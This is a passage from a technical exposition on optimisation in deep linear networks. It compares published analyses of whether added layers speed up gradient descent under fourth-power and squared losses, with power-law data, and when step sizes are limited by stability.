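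A deep network couples the two coordinates through the length of W. Once w_1 is close to 1000, the second coordinate moves as it would in regression with a step 1,000 times as long at L = 2, or 10,000 times as long at L = 3. The first coordinate's effective step grows L times as much, but that coordinate remains stable because its factor contains Δ_1² and its error is small by then.

For L = 2 and q = 4, Arora and colleagues derive a lower bound of y_1/(4ε_1) on the speed-up, where ε_1 is the starting size of w_1. They assume that the starting weights have roughly the same ratio as the targets, and that ε_1 y_1 is much larger than 1. If w_1 starts at 0.1 in the example, the bound is 2,500. Cohen and Razin state more generally that for any even power q of at least 4 and any factor c, there is a regression task on which linear regression needs more than c times as many steps as the deep model,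 when each uses its best constant step size.

Both results describe a discretised version of the end-to-end equation that drops terms proportional to η². These terms matter here because the bound relies on a huge first step, with η = 0.000005, that takes w_1 from 0.1 to about 1,000. In a real two-layer network with w_1 = 0.1, both weights are about 0.32. The same step would raise each to about 1,600, and their product to 2.5 million.

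Updating the layers themselves gives a smaller gain, according to a calculation that is in neither paper. A step with η of about 10⁻⁷ takes the product from 0.1 to 1000, after which the second coordinate's effective step is about 50 times regression's limit. But η has to be right to within about 5%, or the first coordinate diverges. If η is small enough that w_1 never overshoots, wherever it starts, the second coordinate's effective step is at most 2.4/y_1², barely above regression's limit of 2/y_1². The very large gains in this example therefore depend on jumping over the steep part of the loss.

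The comparison also restricts regression to a single step size. With η = 10⁻⁶ for the first step and η = 1 for the second, regression would solve the example almost exactly in two steps. The extra layer automatically produces a similar step-size schedule.

### Why squared loss lacks the effect

With squared loss, the first coordinate's curvature does not fall as its error shrinks. The network's effective step in that coordinate still grows with ‖W‖, so η must be small enough to keep training stable at the end. At the solution, the curvature along W is L times the curvature perpendicular to it. With the best constant step size, each step reduces the error by a factor of three at L = 2 and two at L = 3, while regression reaches the solution in one step.

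Watanabe and colleagues give the same explanation for why the fourth-power result does not carry over to squared loss. The speed-up needs one factor that grows with the map and another that shrinks with the error, and squared loss has only the first.

For L ≥ 3, the closed-loop proof by Arora and colleagues already rules out getting the same motion from regression with an added penalty on W. At L = 2 the answer depends on the loss. For squared loss and inputs with equal variance in every direction, the motion is ordinary gradient flow on the function

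(2/3) ‖W‖³ − ‖W‖ (W · M),

where M is the least-squares solution. Subtracting the regression loss from this function gives the penalty. For the fourth-power loss in the two-coordinate example, no such function exists even at L = 2. One can exist only if W is an eigenvector of the loss's matrix of second derivatives at every W, and the two coordinates generally have different curvatures.

### Experiments with tuned step sizes

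Arora and colleagues tested the effect on their gas-sensor task, starting all weights near zero. They compared a single-layer model with networks of depth 2 and 3 whose hidden layers had one unit each, so the extra layers added almost no computation.

When every model used the same learning rate, 0.001, the deeper networks converged faster with both squared and fourth-power loss. Arora and colleagues did not count this as evidence, because a single rate could suit one depth better than another. They then tried ten learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.5 for each model and kept the one that trained it fastest.

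With squared loss, the deeper networks were now slightly slower than regression. This agrees with the analysis by Saxe and colleagues, but neighbouring learning rates on the grid differed by a factor of two or five, which is coarse for measuring a small difference. With fourth-power loss, both deeper networks were much faster than the single-layer model.

Another experiment on the fourth-power loss compared the L = 3 network with AdaGrad and AdaDelta, two optimisers designed to speed up training. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, and AdaDelta uses a running average instead, so old gradients gradually stop counting. Plain gradient descent trained the deep network faster than either optimiser trained the single-layer model, even with tuned learning rates. On the single-layer model, AdaGrad was slower than plain gradient descent.

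Adam trained the single-layer model considerably faster than gradient descent trained the deep network. Using Adam on networks of depth 2 or 3 was faster still, but these runs all used Adam's default learning rate, so this comparison has the same weakness as the first. Tuning the learning rate for the single-layer model might close some of the gap.

Extra linear layers also sped up training in a nonlinear network. Arora and colleagues took a standard convolutional network for handwritten digits and replaced each of its two fully connected weight matrices with a product of two matrices. This added about 250,000 weights to the original 1.6 million without changing which functions the network could compute. The training loss fell considerably faster, even when they varied the learning rates and the size of the starting weights. They expect added depth to speed up some nonlinear networks and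 slow others. According to Cohen and Razin, several later projects used added linear layers as a practical way to train nonlinear networks faster.

### Squared loss with power-law data

Watanabe and colleagues (2026) found a different speed-up, which occurs with ordinary squared loss. They study regression with one output, many input directions and a noiseless linear target. The input variances fall as a power of their rank, λ_i = i^{−a}, and so do the target's coefficients, β_i = i^{−b}. The combination

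p = (a + 2b − 1)/a

describes how hard the task is. Under gradient flow, the regression loss falls as t^{−p}. A small p means that much of the target lies along low-variance directions, which regression learns last. Watanabe and colleagues call a task hard if p is below 1 and easy if it is above 1. On hard tasks, the length of the target vector grows without limit as the number of input directions increases.

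Their argument uses a second clock, τ, which runs at the speed

dτ/dt = ‖W‖^{2−2/L}.

At L = 1 the two clocks agree. Measured in τ, a network of any depth learns the direction with variance λ_i at about τ = 1/λ_i, just as regression does. The loss therefore falls as τ^{−p} whatever the depth, and depth only changes how fast τ advances.

On a hard task, ‖W‖² grows as τ^{1−p}, because the network keeps learning new directions with large coefficients. The clock then speeds up throughout training. Inserting this growth into the equation for τ and integrating gives

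t ∝ τ^{[1+p(L−1)]/L},

so the loss falls as

t^{−pL/[1+p(L−1)]}.

On an easy task, ‖W‖ stops growing, so depth eventually changes the training speed only by a constant factor, and the loss falls as t^{−p} at every depth. At p = 1, depth adds only a logarithmic factor, so the loss falls as t^{−1} (log t)^{−(L−1)/L}.

For p = 0.5, the formula gives the following exponents. The last column shows how many times longer training must run to reduce the loss a hundredfold.

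| Depth L | Exponent | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 460 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 320 |
| very large | 1 | 100 |

The power laws hold only for a limited time. Eventually the network learns the direction with the lowest variance, and the loss then falls exponentially in τ.

Watanabe and colleagues start counting t only after the network has escaped from near zero. In their main simulations, the weights started at a scale of about 0.02, for which the escape-time formulas give roughly 4 units of time at L = 2, 45 at L = 3 and 2,000 at L = 4, up to constant factors. Subtracting this phase therefore hides a real slowdown from depth. The result on hard tasks does not depend on the subtraction, however, because they prove the same exponents without it for standard random weights, which have no long plateau at a fixed depth.

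With standard weights, the predicted exponents appear only in very high dimensions, because each layer's weights must grow well beyond their starting size and deeper networks spread the growth of W over more layers. In a simulation with p = 0.4 and 8,192 input directions, each layer can become about 20 times larger at L = 2, but only about 5 times larger at L = 4, according to the growth formula. The measured exponents approached the predictions as the dimension increased, but more slowly for deeper networks.

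### Tests on images and nonlinear networks

For a more realistic task, Watanabe and colleagues used CIFAR-5M, a set of about five million small colour images, with the target being whether an image showed an aeroplane. The input variances and target coefficients roughly followed power laws, and the fitted p was 0.478, so the task counts as hard. For L = 1 to 4, the theory predicts exponents of 0.48, 0.65, 0.73 and 0.79.

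With standard random initial weights, the loss fell more steeply in deeper networks. The four curves nearly coincided when plotted against τ, and ‖W‖² grew at about the predicted rate. The targets were real labels, but the loss measured only the excess over the best linear predictor, so the experiment did not test how well a linear model classifies images. Each depth had a single run.

They also trained networks with rectified linear units on the artificial power-law tasks, using 100,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent. At p = 0.6, the deeper networks had lower losses late in training. At p = 1.4, the curves for L = 2, 3 and 4 crossed, and no depth was consistently better. The pattern matches the linear theory, but the differences were smaller, and each curve again came from one run.

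### A disagreement about depth beyond two

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, predicted that depth beyond L = 2 brings no further improvement. They analysed very wide networks with random starting weights on the same kind of power-law data. On hard tasks, they found that the loss falls as t^{−2p/(1+p)} at every depth from two upwards, which matches the formula by Watanabe and colleagues at L = 2. For p = 0.5, both theories give a decay exponent of 0.67 at L = 2, but at L = 4 Bordelon and Pehlevan predict 0.67 and Watanabe and colleagues predict 0.80.

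The prediction builds on *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), which analysed a two-layer linear network trained with a modified form of gradient descent. The paper found that the exponent improved on hard tasks but not on easy ones. Bordelon and Pehlevan assumed that the network's learning speed grows as a power of time, then chose the power that made the equations for the speed and the errors consistent with each other.

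Watanabe and colleagues accept how this argument links the errors to the accumulated learning speed, but object to how it links the speed to the growth of the layers. At L = 2, each layer's contribution to the speed depends on the size of one other layer, but at greater depth it depends on a product of several layers, so the speed responds differently when they grow. Bordelon and Pehlevan used the two-layer relation at every depth without deriving one for deeper networks.

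The objection is convincing for nearly balanced networks, where the end-to-end equation gives the speed directly as ‖W‖^{2−2/L}. This exponent rises from 1 at L = 2 to 1.5 at L = 4. Watanabe and colleagues measured decay exponents close to their formula in simulations with L = 1 to 4, averaged over five random starts. They caution that the two analyses are not directly comparable because they concern different settings. Simulations by Bordelon and Pehlevan show deep networks learning hard tasks faster than regression's exponent allows, but both theories predict this.

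### Counting steps instead of time

The speed-up on hard tasks comes from a growing effective step, but gradient flow ignores the limit on the step size. Watanabe and colleagues do not address whether the speed-up remains when stability limits each step. The following answer is an inference from their formulas and the stability limit.

On a hard task, the network's largest curvature late in training is about λ_max ‖W‖^{2−2/L}, where λ_max is the largest input variance. The extra factor of L along W hardly matters, because W by then lies mostly along low-variance directions. The largest stable step is therefore

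η = 2 / (λ_max ‖W‖^{2−2/L}).

Such a step advances τ by η‖W‖^{2−2/L} = 2/λ_max, the same amount as a step of regression at its own stability limit. As τ speeds up relative to training time, the network's largest stable step size shrinks by the same factor. The loss therefore falls as n^{−p} in the number of steps n at every depth, so extra layers no longer improve the exponent.

A constant step size is slightly worse for the network, because it must be small enough for the largest ‖W‖, which occurs at the end of the run. The table shows this for p = 0.5 and λ_max = 1, assuming that ‖W‖² equals τ^{1/2} exactly. Each run uses the inverse of the largest curvature as its step size and ends at τ = 1,000,000, where the loss is the same at every depth up to a constant factor.

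| Depth L | Gradient-flow time | Largest curvature at the end | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 42,000 | 32 | 1,330,000 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 100 | 1,500,000 |

The network with L = 3 is 67 times as fast as regression in gradient-flow time, but it takes 1.5 times as many steps, even without the escape phase.

The published simulations do not contradict this, because every depth in a comparison used the same small learning rate. In the simulations with p = 0.6 and 2,048 input directions, the target vector has a length of about 24. The largest stable learning rates at a balanced solution are then about 2 for regression, 0.085 at L = 2, 0.030 at L = 3 and 0.017 at L = 4. All the runs used 0.01, so regression could have taken steps nearly 200 times as large, and the deepest network less than twice as large. On the image data, regression's limit was about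 1,000 times the learning rate of 0.002.

Extra layers therefore speed up training when all depths share a small learning rate, but linear regression with a tuned learning rate should train at least as fast as the deep network. Raising the network's learning rate above its stability limit is unlikely to help, because the parameters then oscillate along the highest-curvature direction and the loss stops falling. This estimate covers only plain gradient descent with squared loss, since momentum and adaptive optimisers have different stability limits.

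A theorem for L = 2 supports the same conclusion. *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) considers losses whose curvature in W lies between two positive constants, μ and K. With a step size of 1/K, each step of regression is guaranteed to multiply the loss by at most 1 − μ/K. Near a solution, the guarantee for the two-layer network is worse by a factor of up to the condition number of the map that turns the regression gradient into the layers' gradients. Suitable starting weights bring this number close to 1, so the guarantee can approach regression's but not beat it. The theorem doesn't cover the fourth-power loss, because that loss's curvature can vanish at the minimum and has no upper limit.

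With squared loss, the network can sometimes do better than the worst-case guarantee. The preconditioner gives extra weight to errors along W, which helps if W points along the direction that regression learns most slowly. In the earlier example, with input variances of 1 and 0.01 and a solution along the low-variance input, the condition number is 100 for regression and 20 for the network at L = 5. With the best constant step size for each model, reducing the error a hundredfold near the solution takes the network about 46 steps, compared with 230 for regression.

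This gain remains even when stability limits the learning rate, because it changes the ratio between the curvatures. But it applies to only one direction. If a third input also has a variance of 0.01 and the target does not depend on it, any starting error along that input shrinks as slowly as in regression, and the condition number is 100 again.
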